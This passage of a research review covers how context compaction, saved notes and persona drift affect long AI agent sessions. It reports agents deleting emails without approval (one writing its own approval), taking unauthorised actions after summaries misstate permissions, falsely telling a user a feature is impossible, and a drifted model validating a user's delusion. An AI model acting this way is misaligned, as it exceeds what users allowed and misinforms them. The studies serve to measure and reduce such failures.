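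The comparison between sessions with and without the repeated rule is the best-controlled part of the experiment, since both versions started from the same summaries and the same inbox. Repeating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half, so the missing rule clearly caused some of the deletions.

Losing the rule can't have caused the remaining 13 cases, because the user's latest message contained it when the agent resumed. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. One possible cause is the summary's description of the task. In one session without the reminder, the summary had changed the task from "suggest what to delete" to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads this may assume the user has already agreed to the deletions.

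The agents could also have started deleting because they were further into their sessions. Before compaction, the script had also told them to keep going, and they hadn't deleted anything, so that message alone wasn't enough to cause the deletions. But no agent continued past 100,000 tokens with its full history, so the experiment can't show how many of the 30 sessions would have gone wrong without compaction. The model's context window holds about 128,000 tokens, so the researchers could have run a short control.

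### How often rules survive a summary

To measure the loss of rules more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as using metric units or drafting emails without sending them, and added one at a time to the first user message of a long history. They used 50 histories each of agents using tools, research with a web browser, and chats with ChatGPT. Most were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still there.

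On average, 17 percent of the rules survived. That average covers eight methods, two of which don't write a summary and kept almost nothing. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual tokens. The six summarising methods averaged about 23 percent, with large differences between them. These are the results, in percent, for three of the models:

| Model and summary request | Agents | Research | Chats |
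|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, general | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a heading for constraints | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with a heading for constraints | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini did best even though its histories were about 220,000 tokens long. For both models that used a heading for constraints, the heading helped in the agent and research sessions but not in the chats. The researchers made each chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser had many topics to cover and may have treated a rule from the first conversation as no longer applying.

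Rules were also more likely to be kept if they came later in the history. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the agent sessions with the constraints heading, it kept 36 percent of the rules from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message. Summaries also kept more rules when the history was shorter. In the agent sessions, the best results were around 90 percent at 10,000 tokens. The summaries were almost as long for short histories as for long ones, so the summary of a long history has to cover much more material in the same few hundred tokens, which leaves less room for each rule.

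Users can make a summary slightly more likely to keep an instruction. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention in the agent sessions from 24.4 to 38.3 percent with the same model and heading. Repeating a rule also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

To see how the loss affected behaviour, the researchers tested six of the rules by giving gpt-oss-120b a task and letting it respond freely. These are the shares of clear-cut responses that followed the rule:

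| What the model received | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary with the rule added afterwards | 99.7% |

After ordinary compaction, the model followed the user's rules hardly more often than if the user had never stated them. But it did better with a summary along with the rule than with the full history, where it can overlook a rule that is still in its context. Compaction can therefore make an agent more consistent if the rule is kept.

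### High scores with missing rules

Losing rules doesn't necessarily lower an agent's score on its task. Salle and colleagues tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They triggered compaction at lengths from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run at 160,000 tokens and two at 380,000, but its scores barely changed. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6, which also has a million-token window, were similarly steady. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 38 percent on the research papers at 160,000 tokens and about 60 percent at 260,000 and above.

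The agents kept their work in files, so they could recover most of what they needed by rereading them. Only the first message contained the rules for rebuilding programs, which banned copying the original program, using the internet, and deriving the new version from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the summary request explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Some of that increase may come from the mix of models. The GPT models dropped more than one rule on average from the start, and they probably make up more of the later summaries because they compacted more often.

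Zahn and Chana found a similar decline in a simulated project. They scattered 20 decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, through an 88-turn conversation. After one round of compaction, 91 percent of the decisions survived, falling to 62 percent after two rounds and 46 percent after three. Each round also increased the overall compression, from 9 times to 31 times, so the decline could be due to repeated summarising, shorter summaries or both.

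A harness can preserve rules in the original task by putting the task back into the context beside the summary after every compaction. A rule that the user added later would still depend on the summary. Belcak and colleagues used this method while keeping contexts below limits of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, which forced much more frequent compaction. Across six sets of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above their full-history results.

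### Which rules real users lose

Real users add instructions throughout a session, so Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded sessions between people and the coding agent Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that were still in force before a compaction, then checked whether the next summary preserved them. It classified 81 percent as preserved, while a second model's figure was about 75 percent.

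Summaries dropped only 6.2 percent of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8 percent of exclusions, such as leaving a particular file alone. The request to see every email is also a process instruction. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can't build a feature without knowing what it is, but it can carry on without pausing for review.

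A missing rule often makes no difference. Half of the dropped constraints that could be followed up never became relevant again. Among the rest, agents violated 7 of 24, compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule in 0.6 percent of the cases where a summary had dropped it and 0.3 percent where it hadn't. Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but the differences could easily be chance. Summarising also can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations, because in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first summary.

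These results don't contradict the email experiment, where the rule banned the obvious next step and the agent had a tool for taking it. In a programming session, by contrast, an agent may never have a reason to touch the file the user excluded.

### Why 17 percent and 81 percent can both be right

The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues left out instructions that define the task, while Salle and colleagues included feature requirements, which rarely get lost. About 74 percent of the other constraints in the real sessions survived, so this difference in definition explains only a small part of the gap. Salle and colleagues' judge was also more lenient, because it counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it.

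The choice of model seems to matter much more. Wang and colleagues mostly used open models, whose summaries kept about 9 percent of the rules on average, while GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50 percent. The program-rebuilding task allows a closer comparison because every model had the same harness, rules and request for a summary. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, keeping about 83 percent, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 and kept about 9 percent.

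The gap was probably wider because Wang and colleagues put each rule in the first message, the hardest position in most of their tests, whereas the real users could give instructions at any point. The real constraints were also about the work in progress, while a rule about metric units may have been unrelated to the history around it.

Realistic rules are often lost too. Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that people had written in software bug reports, using the records of agents that had worked on those reports, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. These rules were relevant to the work, but they came in the only user message, at the start of about 104,000 tokens, and the researchers again used open models to write the summaries.

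### Keeping rules outside the summary

When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the general request that told the model to preserve every rule, retention in the chats rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with Qwen3, but most rules were still missing.

Storing the rules separately worked much better. A small model read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting instruction to a list. At compaction, the harness added the list to the end of the summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the rules, depending on the kind of history. A model that was then asked to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it chose correctly 93 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent with the summary alone. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

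The test rules were fairly easy to spot, because most began with "For the rest of this session". Real users are often less clear about how long an instruction applies, and the small model leaves out doubtful cases. The published design also has no step for removing rules. If the concert organiser later writes "you can send the rest without asking", the old rule stays on the list, and the assistant might keep asking for permission. Listing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow it, as the 13 sessions with a repeated rule show.

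Exact facts need a different kind of storage, because there can be thousands of them. Zahn and Chana put their drug measurements in a database and had the model look up each one when needed, which gave the right answer every time. Belcak and colleagues propose keeping a complete record of the conversation and giving the agent a tool to search it. The agent would have a reason to search if asked for the composer's birth date, but not if asked to email the performers, because nothing in that request suggests that the user once set a rule about emails.

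## Whether an agent keeps its plan after its history is summarised

Suppose at turn 58 of the concert session, the assistant works out how to send the rehearsal times to all the performers through the hall's booking system. At turn 60, before it sends anything, the software replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary may contain every name, date and instruction, but the assistant could still start writing separate emails, or tell the user that the booking system can't send messages.

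Woolford and Suzuki found a coding session in which an agent lost its plan in this way. They restarted the session many times from just before compaction and varied how the harness shortened the history.

### A decision made before any code was written

The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, in a harness called Pi. Another model played a user who got stray line breaks, spaces and indentation when selecting part of a reply with the mouse and pasting it. The user asked the agent to find out why, get one case working through an ordinary Pi extension (an add-on), and report anything an extension couldn't do.

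Over 333 log entries, the agent discovered that an extension could reach the part of Pi that runs the screen, and so could clean up copied text before it reached the clipboard. It decided to do this but stated the decision only in its reasoning. Its context was compacted before it had written any of the extension, and the new context contained none of that reasoning. The agent then built a workaround and told the user, "The mouse-selection copy has no hook", meaning that an extension could not change it. When the user objected, the agent found the hook again.

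### Restarting the session

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session and the agent's files as they stood just before compaction. Each new run started from this copy and lasted until the agent returned control to the user or reached a time limit (90 minutes, or 155 for the slower full-history runs). A run counted as keeping the plan if the agent's finished code changed Pi's own mouse copying so that the user could select and copy as usual. Three instances of Claude Opus scored the code without knowing which method had shortened the history, and they agreed on every run.

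The experiment compared three methods:

- **Pi's ordinary summary.** The model summarises the session under fixed headings, without seeing the agent's earlier reasoning.
- **pi-vcc.** This popular extension keeps the most recent stretch in shortened form and reduces everything older to a digest. The agent can search the older entries, but not its reasoning.
- **transparent-compact-pi (TC).** Woolford designed this method. It keeps all the user's messages and all the agent's visible text, word for word and in order, but drops tool results and reasoning. It also tells the agent what is missing and provides a tool that searches the full record, including the reasoning.

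These are the runs that kept the plan:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 15 of 15 | – |
| TC | 24 of 35 | – |
| TC without its guidance | 20 of 35 | – |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 | 14 of 20 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | – |
| Ordinary summary | 13 of 35 | 0 of 20 |

The full-history runs show that the agent would have kept its plan if its history had not been summarised. These runs needed a larger context window, so the researchers used a slightly less precise form of the same model, which should have made the task harder, if anything.

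TC's lead over each of the other two methods was too large to attribute to chance. To find out what caused it, the researchers removed one feature at a time. Removing the guidance about what was missing lowered the count from 24 to 20, but this is inconclusive because 35 runs were too few to detect anything but a large drop.

Even without access to the reasoning, agents kept the plan in 57 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the other two methods combined. Terra's 14 successes also came without that access. Access to the reasoning had seemed a more likely cause because the agent had stated its decision only there. The researchers left pi-vcc out of the Terra comparison because its digest cut off the user's request, and in five of ten trial runs the agent stopped to ask for the rest.

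### False beliefs created by a summary

In 26 of its 35 ordinary summaries, Qwen flatly denied that an extension could change Pi's mouse copying, although the agent had already worked out how to do it. The model writing the summary hadn't seen that reasoning and reported an open question as a negative finding. Once this hallucination is in the context, nothing distinguishes it from what the agent established.

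Some agents then treated the denial as their own discovery. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection", the function that copies selected text. Twelve agents did check a specific claim in their summaries, nearly always one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle.

The damage done by the denials is harder to judge. In the Qwen runs, they had no clear link to whether the agent kept its plan, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen log entries. The same false belief also arose without a written summary. Among runs where the agent dropped the plan, it was the main reason in 8 of 11 TC runs and 13 of 23 pi-vcc runs. Even with the full history, six of the 15 agents raised similar doubts, but most settled them within an entry or two. After compaction, an agent could easily come to the same doubt again by reading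 Pi's code, but it no longer had the answer.

In all 20 Terra runs, the summary described the work as a finished investigation that had found no hook, and the agent dropped the plan. Because every summary had this error, we can't use these runs to separate the effect of the false finding from that of the missing plan.

Web searches can go wrong in the same way. In *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 models summarised unfinished tasks, and another model continued from each summary. One task was to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s. The new school had a Latin name and stood in a town dating from the second half of the 19th century. Just before the summary, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which came from such a merger, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew and the town is too old. In the original run, the agent kept searching and found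 the right school. But one model's summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from it gave the wrong answer two steps later. All 12 summaries also included "gold-rush town" as part of the question, although it was a guess from the agent's own search terms.

Both examples are failures that researchers picked out for study. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often summaries misstate what an agent was allowed to do, using invented office and coding tasks with a complete record of the agent's permissions. Two small open-weight models wrote about 2,100 summaries. An approval that the record contradicted appeared in 0.1 percent of one model's summaries and 1.3 percent of the other's. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2 and 2.4 percent. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers checked only summaries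 that a simple program had flagged.

These errors were rare, but a false approval could lead the agent to take an unauthorised action. In one task, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary presented it as still valid. Chu replayed such cases with the false sentences replaced by neutral text, and the number of runs with an unauthorised action fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. No runs with the full history had one. In a later set, the number fell less, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Removing invented restrictions had no reliable effect.

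### How agents recovered the plan

None of the three methods put the decision itself into the new context. In six TC runs, the agent searched the record and found its earlier plan. Five of those agents adopted the plan at once and kept it. The sixth had already settled on another approach.

Most successful agents instead re-read Pi's code and worked the plan out again. Some agents concluded from the code that the copying function is fixed when Pi starts, while others saw from the same lines that an extension could replace it. Their expectations seem to explain the difference. Across all the Qwen runs with compaction, agents that had mentioned the hook before opening the relevant file kept the plan in 65 of 76 cases (86 percent), compared with 38 of 86 (44 percent) for agents that opened the file without having mentioned it.

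The agent's own earlier words could create that expectation. Right after first considering the hook in its reasoning, it wrote in its visible text that it would check how extensions were "wired" to the running screen, and it then searched for that connection. The sentence hints at a plan without stating it, and TC keeps it word for word. In the 70 Qwen runs without access to the earlier reasoning, 28 agents quoted or paraphrased the sentence. Of these, 21 kept the plan (75 percent), compared with 19 of the other 42 (45 percent). Agents that were more thorough for some other reason might have been more likely both to cite the sentence and to keep the plan, so these comparisons don't prove that the sentence caused the difference.

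The guidance also affected what agents searched for. Agents that had it looked for earlier designs or decisions in 8 of their 37 searches, while agents with the same tool but no guidance did so in none of their 37. This may help explain why Salle and colleagues found little or no benefit from saving the full history to a file and mentioning the file in the summary. Two models' scores on reproducing research papers barely changed, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 38 to about 24 percent.

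### How far the result applies

Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because the agent had failed in it, so their counts don't measure how often compaction makes agents drop their plans. They found only a few similar cases, none as clear. The compaction also came at an unusually bad time, when the agent had made its decision but had not yet saved any of the resulting work to disk. When Chen and colleagues summarised the agents' history a quarter of the way through coding tasks, the agents completed 64 percent of them, compared with 86 percent when the summary came three quarters of the way through, partly because more of the work was already in the files.

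Woolford also designed TC, the winning method. He and Suzuki registered their hypotheses in advance and had the code scored blind, which makes bias in the scoring unlikely. But they still chose the case, and it suited TC because the decision appeared only in reasoning that the summarising model couldn't see. Letting that model read the reasoning might help some agents. In tests by Salle and colleagues, removing the reasoning before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 59 to 43 percent, but didn't lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. TC may also help stronger models less. In an earlier study by Woolford, its advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with GPT-6.1 Sol.

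An agent that drops its plan can still do good work. Some agents built a separate command for copying clean text, which is a reasonable design. But most of the agents that dropped the plan did so because they wrongly believed it was impossible.

### Unstable behaviour after repeated summaries

A broader study from August 2026 suggests that summaries can disrupt an agent even when it can look up everything it has lost. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that keep their data throughout a task. They limited the agent's context to about 4,000 tokens and ran each of 168 tasks twice. These are the results for the model MiniMax-M3, in percent:

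| What the agent received | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 86 | 77 | 17 |
| Ordinary summaries | 71 | 60 | 24 |
| Summaries with an improved prompt | 77 | 67 | 20 |
| Most recent history only | 64 | 53 | 21 |

With ordinary summaries, the agent failed more often and its results varied more between runs. The share of tasks it solved once but not twice rose from 17 to 24 percent.

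Like Woolford and Suzuki, Min and colleagues restarted agents from the same state with different versions of the history. They did this at 590 compaction points and followed each agent for up to five actions. At the first action, agents given a new summary made about 11 more blocked or failed attempts per hundred than agents that still had the recent history in full. From the second action on, they also repeated noticeably more of their earlier calls.

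Agents working from summaries also had trouble recognising that they had finished. In a test with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the researchers sampled the agent's next action at the point where it should have ended the task. The agent ended it in 45 percent of samples with a summary and 67 percent with the full history. The summaries may have omitted or misdescribed the agent's progress, or the agent may have used them poorly. The experiments don't fully separate these causes.

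Such small contexts force an agent to summarise very often. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the two models with million-token windows had steady scores when compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or more. A better summary prompt can also help. Min and colleagues improved theirs by comparing summaries that led to more blocked and repeated actions with summaries that led to fewer. With the improved prompt, another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, solved 84.5 percent of the tasks, slightly more than the 82.7 percent it solved with its full history.

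### What saved notes restore, and what they get wrong

Notes that assistants and agents save for later sessions can restore facts a model could not otherwise know. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with a project that had two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Without a note from the first session, agents in the second called the choice "a genuine tie" and picked the wrong module in all five trials, but with the note they chose correctly every time. A small model benefited as much as a leading one. Agents can therefore use a clear, relevant note, but the notes they write for themselves are often less accurate.

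A model's note on a chat can turn a passing remark into a lasting trait. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), users mentioned anxiety about numbers or forms during a chat about something else, such as a dinner menu. Depending on the model, 78 to 100 percent of the resulting notes recorded the anxiety. The effect on later answers was much smaller, and only one of five models clearly left out more of the important information than it did after the same chat without the remark.

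An agent's notes can also extend a permission beyond what the user meant. *The Memory Trap* (2026) had Claude models write notes after harmless sessions in which the user objected to requests for confirmation, then tested the models on 200 tasks where they should have asked first. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an unsafe action in about 80 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 in about 5 percent. Every model did worse with notes than without. Notes that seemed limited to the original situation led to unsafe actions almost as often as broad ones. If the concert organiser once says "just send this one", a later session could start with a note that she doesn't want to check emails.

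An assistant may save its own suggestion as the user's decision. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant offers, for example, to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts the offer in one history and ignores it in the other. When two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved an ignored offer, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. Turning memory on made the agents carry out 4 to 14 percentage points more of the ignored offers, depending on the agent and model.

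Poor notes were only part of the cause. In a separate test with the complete conversations in context, Qwen3.8-Flash acted correctly in both halves of only 14 percent of the pairs. The researchers then added a record of who had proposed each arrangement and whether the user had accepted it, and a check of this record before any consequential action. With one memory system, this cut Qwen's unauthorised actions from 44 to 8 percent, but the model still got both halves right in only 51 percent of the pairs.

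## Why tone and persona shift even when nothing has been forgotten

Researchers use the term persona drift for a shift in a model's manner or expressed character away from its usual one. It can happen even when every name, date and instruction is still in the context. For example, an assistant helping a user plan a concert might begin with two-line replies and, if asked at turn 3 which piece should come last, list some options. By turn 55, it might write longer replies that each open with praise for the programme, and answer the same question by saying it has always loved the slow movement.

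A model's tone may drift because opening instructions, such as a system prompt asking for short, neutral replies, lose influence as more text follows them. It may also drift because the model picks up the manner of the conversation, since a warm transcript makes warm replies more likely. If the cause is fading instructions, any long text should produce drift, and more text should produce more of it. Drift caused by the conversation's content should depend on what the text contains and could begin within a few turns.

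### Opening instructions that lose influence

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an important source of the idea that instructions fade. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be joyful. The researchers went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question and had a program score the answer, for example by checking whether it was in French.

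In 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, the copies gradually stopped following their own prompts and began to follow their partners' prompts, which they had never seen. The fading influence of a copy's own prompt can't explain the second change, because the copy could pick up a joyful manner only from its partner's messages.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring how much attention a smaller Llama model gave to its system prompt, using one of the model's many sets of attention weights. The prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between replies, after the other speaker had written something. Attention dilution alone would have shrunk the share steadily as the text grew, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own text stays close to what the prompt set up, while the other speaker's text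 brings in unrelated material.

They acknowledge that this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. They then raised the prompt's share of attention directly, changing a share of *π* to

*π*^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1

and scaling down the attention to everything else. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. The models followed their prompts better, at some cost to their scores on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked about as well, and better late in the conversation. But extra attention to an instruction would probably make a model follow it more closely whatever had caused the drift, so this success is weak evidence about the cause.

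*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) still lists the fading of lasting instructions among several causes of decline in long conversations, along with interference from earlier errors. But a model's default manner comes mostly from post-training, and the context may contain no instruction that describes it. In that case, fading instructions can't explain a change in that manner.

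### A direction inside the model

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this default manner in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers told each model to answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. They averaged the activations from each character's in-role replies and, separately, from the replies the model gave as its normal self.

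Lu and colleagues subtract the characters' average activations from the normal assistant's to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual persona. Moving the activations along the axis also changes the model's behaviour. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

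The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing sessions, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. When users worked through emotional problems, or discussed AI and self-awareness, the tested models moved much further from the assistant end. All three showed this pattern, whichever model played the user. None had a system prompt, so fading instructions can't explain the difference.

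The latest message mattered most. Its meaning accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away from it. In one conversation that began with a prompt to play a criminal, Qwen returned to its usual range after several practical questions, so a model's manner can recover without anyone shortening the conversation.

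Lu and colleagues also tested what happens if a model can't move far along the axis. Their method, activation capping, checks the position in a group of layers as the model works:

new position = the larger of the old position and a fixed minimum

The researchers set the minimum for capping near the assistant's typical position, so a model already close to its usual persona was mostly unaffected. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, without lowering the model's scores on four ability tests. The researchers also took a few conversations in which models had drifted and replayed the same user messages with capping. In one, a user who believed they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen originally replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, its replies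 were more cautious.

These replays did not restore any lost instructions, which suggests that drift is at least partly a change in how the model responds to text it still has. But the 60 percent figure comes from deliberate attempts to change the persona all at once, and the evidence on gradual drift is limited to a handful of cases. The users were simulated, and none of the three models used reasoning or was among the strongest available.

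### Real coding sessions and meaningless text

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much longer interactions in *CONTEXTECHO*. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who worked with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied a session, asked a question unrelated to the work in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

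One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies on a scale from 0 to 3. A reply that disclaimed personal preferences scored 3, and one that picked Python without that disclaimer scored 0. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text that matched the real session's length and pattern of turns. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

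They first ran 23 models on one session, in which the user had written 1,242 messages. For 17 of the models, the gap reached the study's threshold of 0.30. These are five of the results, averaged over 12 points in the session:

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
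| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A small gap can mean that a model wasn't very reserved to begin with. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored below 1 even after filler.

The models answered questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" equally well after the real session and after filler, and their answers to "Who are you?" barely changed, so they hadn't become confused. But when asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models broke the format more often after the real session than after filler. Several other models kept to the format but wrote far longer replies. Requests that specified the exact output, such as a fixed piece of JSON, were unaffected in the one model tested.

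### Why forgetting doesn't explain the gap

Filler pushes the start of the context as far back as a real session of the same length does. If length alone caused the drift, the model's manner should have been the same in both conditions. Real sessions with shuffled messages and real sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the original session, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the particular history.

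The drift also began early. On the long session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, where a step is a single message from the user or the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. By step 1,000 the gaps had grown to 0.92 and 1.00, but most of the change had come within the first 25 steps. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Those measurements used a fixed length of history, which would hide any effect of a growing context, but a check with the full history showed no clear growth in drift either.

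Compaction removes old text, so it should increase drift if forgetting is the cause and reduce it if accumulated text is the cause. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Claude Sonnet 5, the model tested, had an average gap of only about 0.17, so even a complete return to normal would have changed the score by only that much. The margin of error (−0.07 to +0.02) rules out a full reset but not the removal of almost half the drift.

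Length may still have some effect. In another comparison, the gap was 0.20 when measured against filler and 0.68 when measured against a conversation with no earlier text. Meaningless text therefore seems to have changed the model's manner too, possibly by more than the real content did. The filler experiment shows that content contributes to drift but doesn't rule out other causes.

Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to their usual persona, which seems to conflict with these results. But they measured replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted coding sessions with personal questions. A model's internal position can also recover without its replies scoring any better, as happened when Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis.

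### Disagreement between judges, and newer models

Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 depending on which of five models judged the replies, so even its direction varied. The combined estimate was 0.04, about 1 percent of the scale.

The evidence is better for models that drift more. All the judges ranked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average gap across 19 models on the long session was the same as with the original judge. Simple measures that need no judge, such as reply length and the number of hedging phrases, also showed the shift.

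A harder problem is that most of the 23 models were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so they may have been imitating Claude's manner rather than drifting from their own. Imitation would still be an effect of the transcript's content, but in ordinary use the transcript contains the model's own replies, which begin in its usual manner. Ding and colleagues haven't tested whether all 23 models would drift as much in their own sessions. Sessions from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift in Claude Sonnet 5 as sessions from Codex did.

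In July and September 2026, they tested newer models on ten of the sessions, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| Model | Month | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.01 |

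Newer models don't reliably drift less. The gap grew from almost nothing in Opus 4.8 to the largest in the table in Opus 5, but it nearly disappeared between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Differences in post-training seem a likely reason, but the study doesn't test this.

### Where long conversations end up

If content changes a model's manner, a conversation between two models should depend on which models are talking. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used those numbers to compare where the conversations ended.

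When two copies of the same model talked, their conversations started close to those of other models but ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the researchers gave both copies a neutral role. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which Ko and Geiping cite. Over 90 percent of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

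Each model may have reached these end states by returning to its own habits as the shared opening lost influence, or two copies may have reinforced each other's habits. Conversations between different models are more informative, because the opening stays the same while the partner changes. In these conversations, the two models' final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than when each had talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27 percent of the way towards its partner's usual end region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent. Models that talked to Claude Haiku also commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

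Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, and that reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced it. But in a later experiment in which a system prompt assigned the model a character, drift was still growing after 28 turns.

### Reminders that restore the usual manner

That experiment, by Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with ADHD who tell a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 1,200 conversations, the researchers compared several kinds of reminder, some on a fixed schedule and others only when the ratings had moved too far from their starting point. The last column shows how much each one slowed the decline after turn 8:

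| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall benefit and usually led to more reminders than the fixed schedule did. The reminder's content mattered much more than its timing. For the specific correction, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the starting ratings and wrote a few sentences about what had changed. This method had an advantage in the test, because the model that wrote the corrections was given the judges' ratings on the same items that determined the final score.

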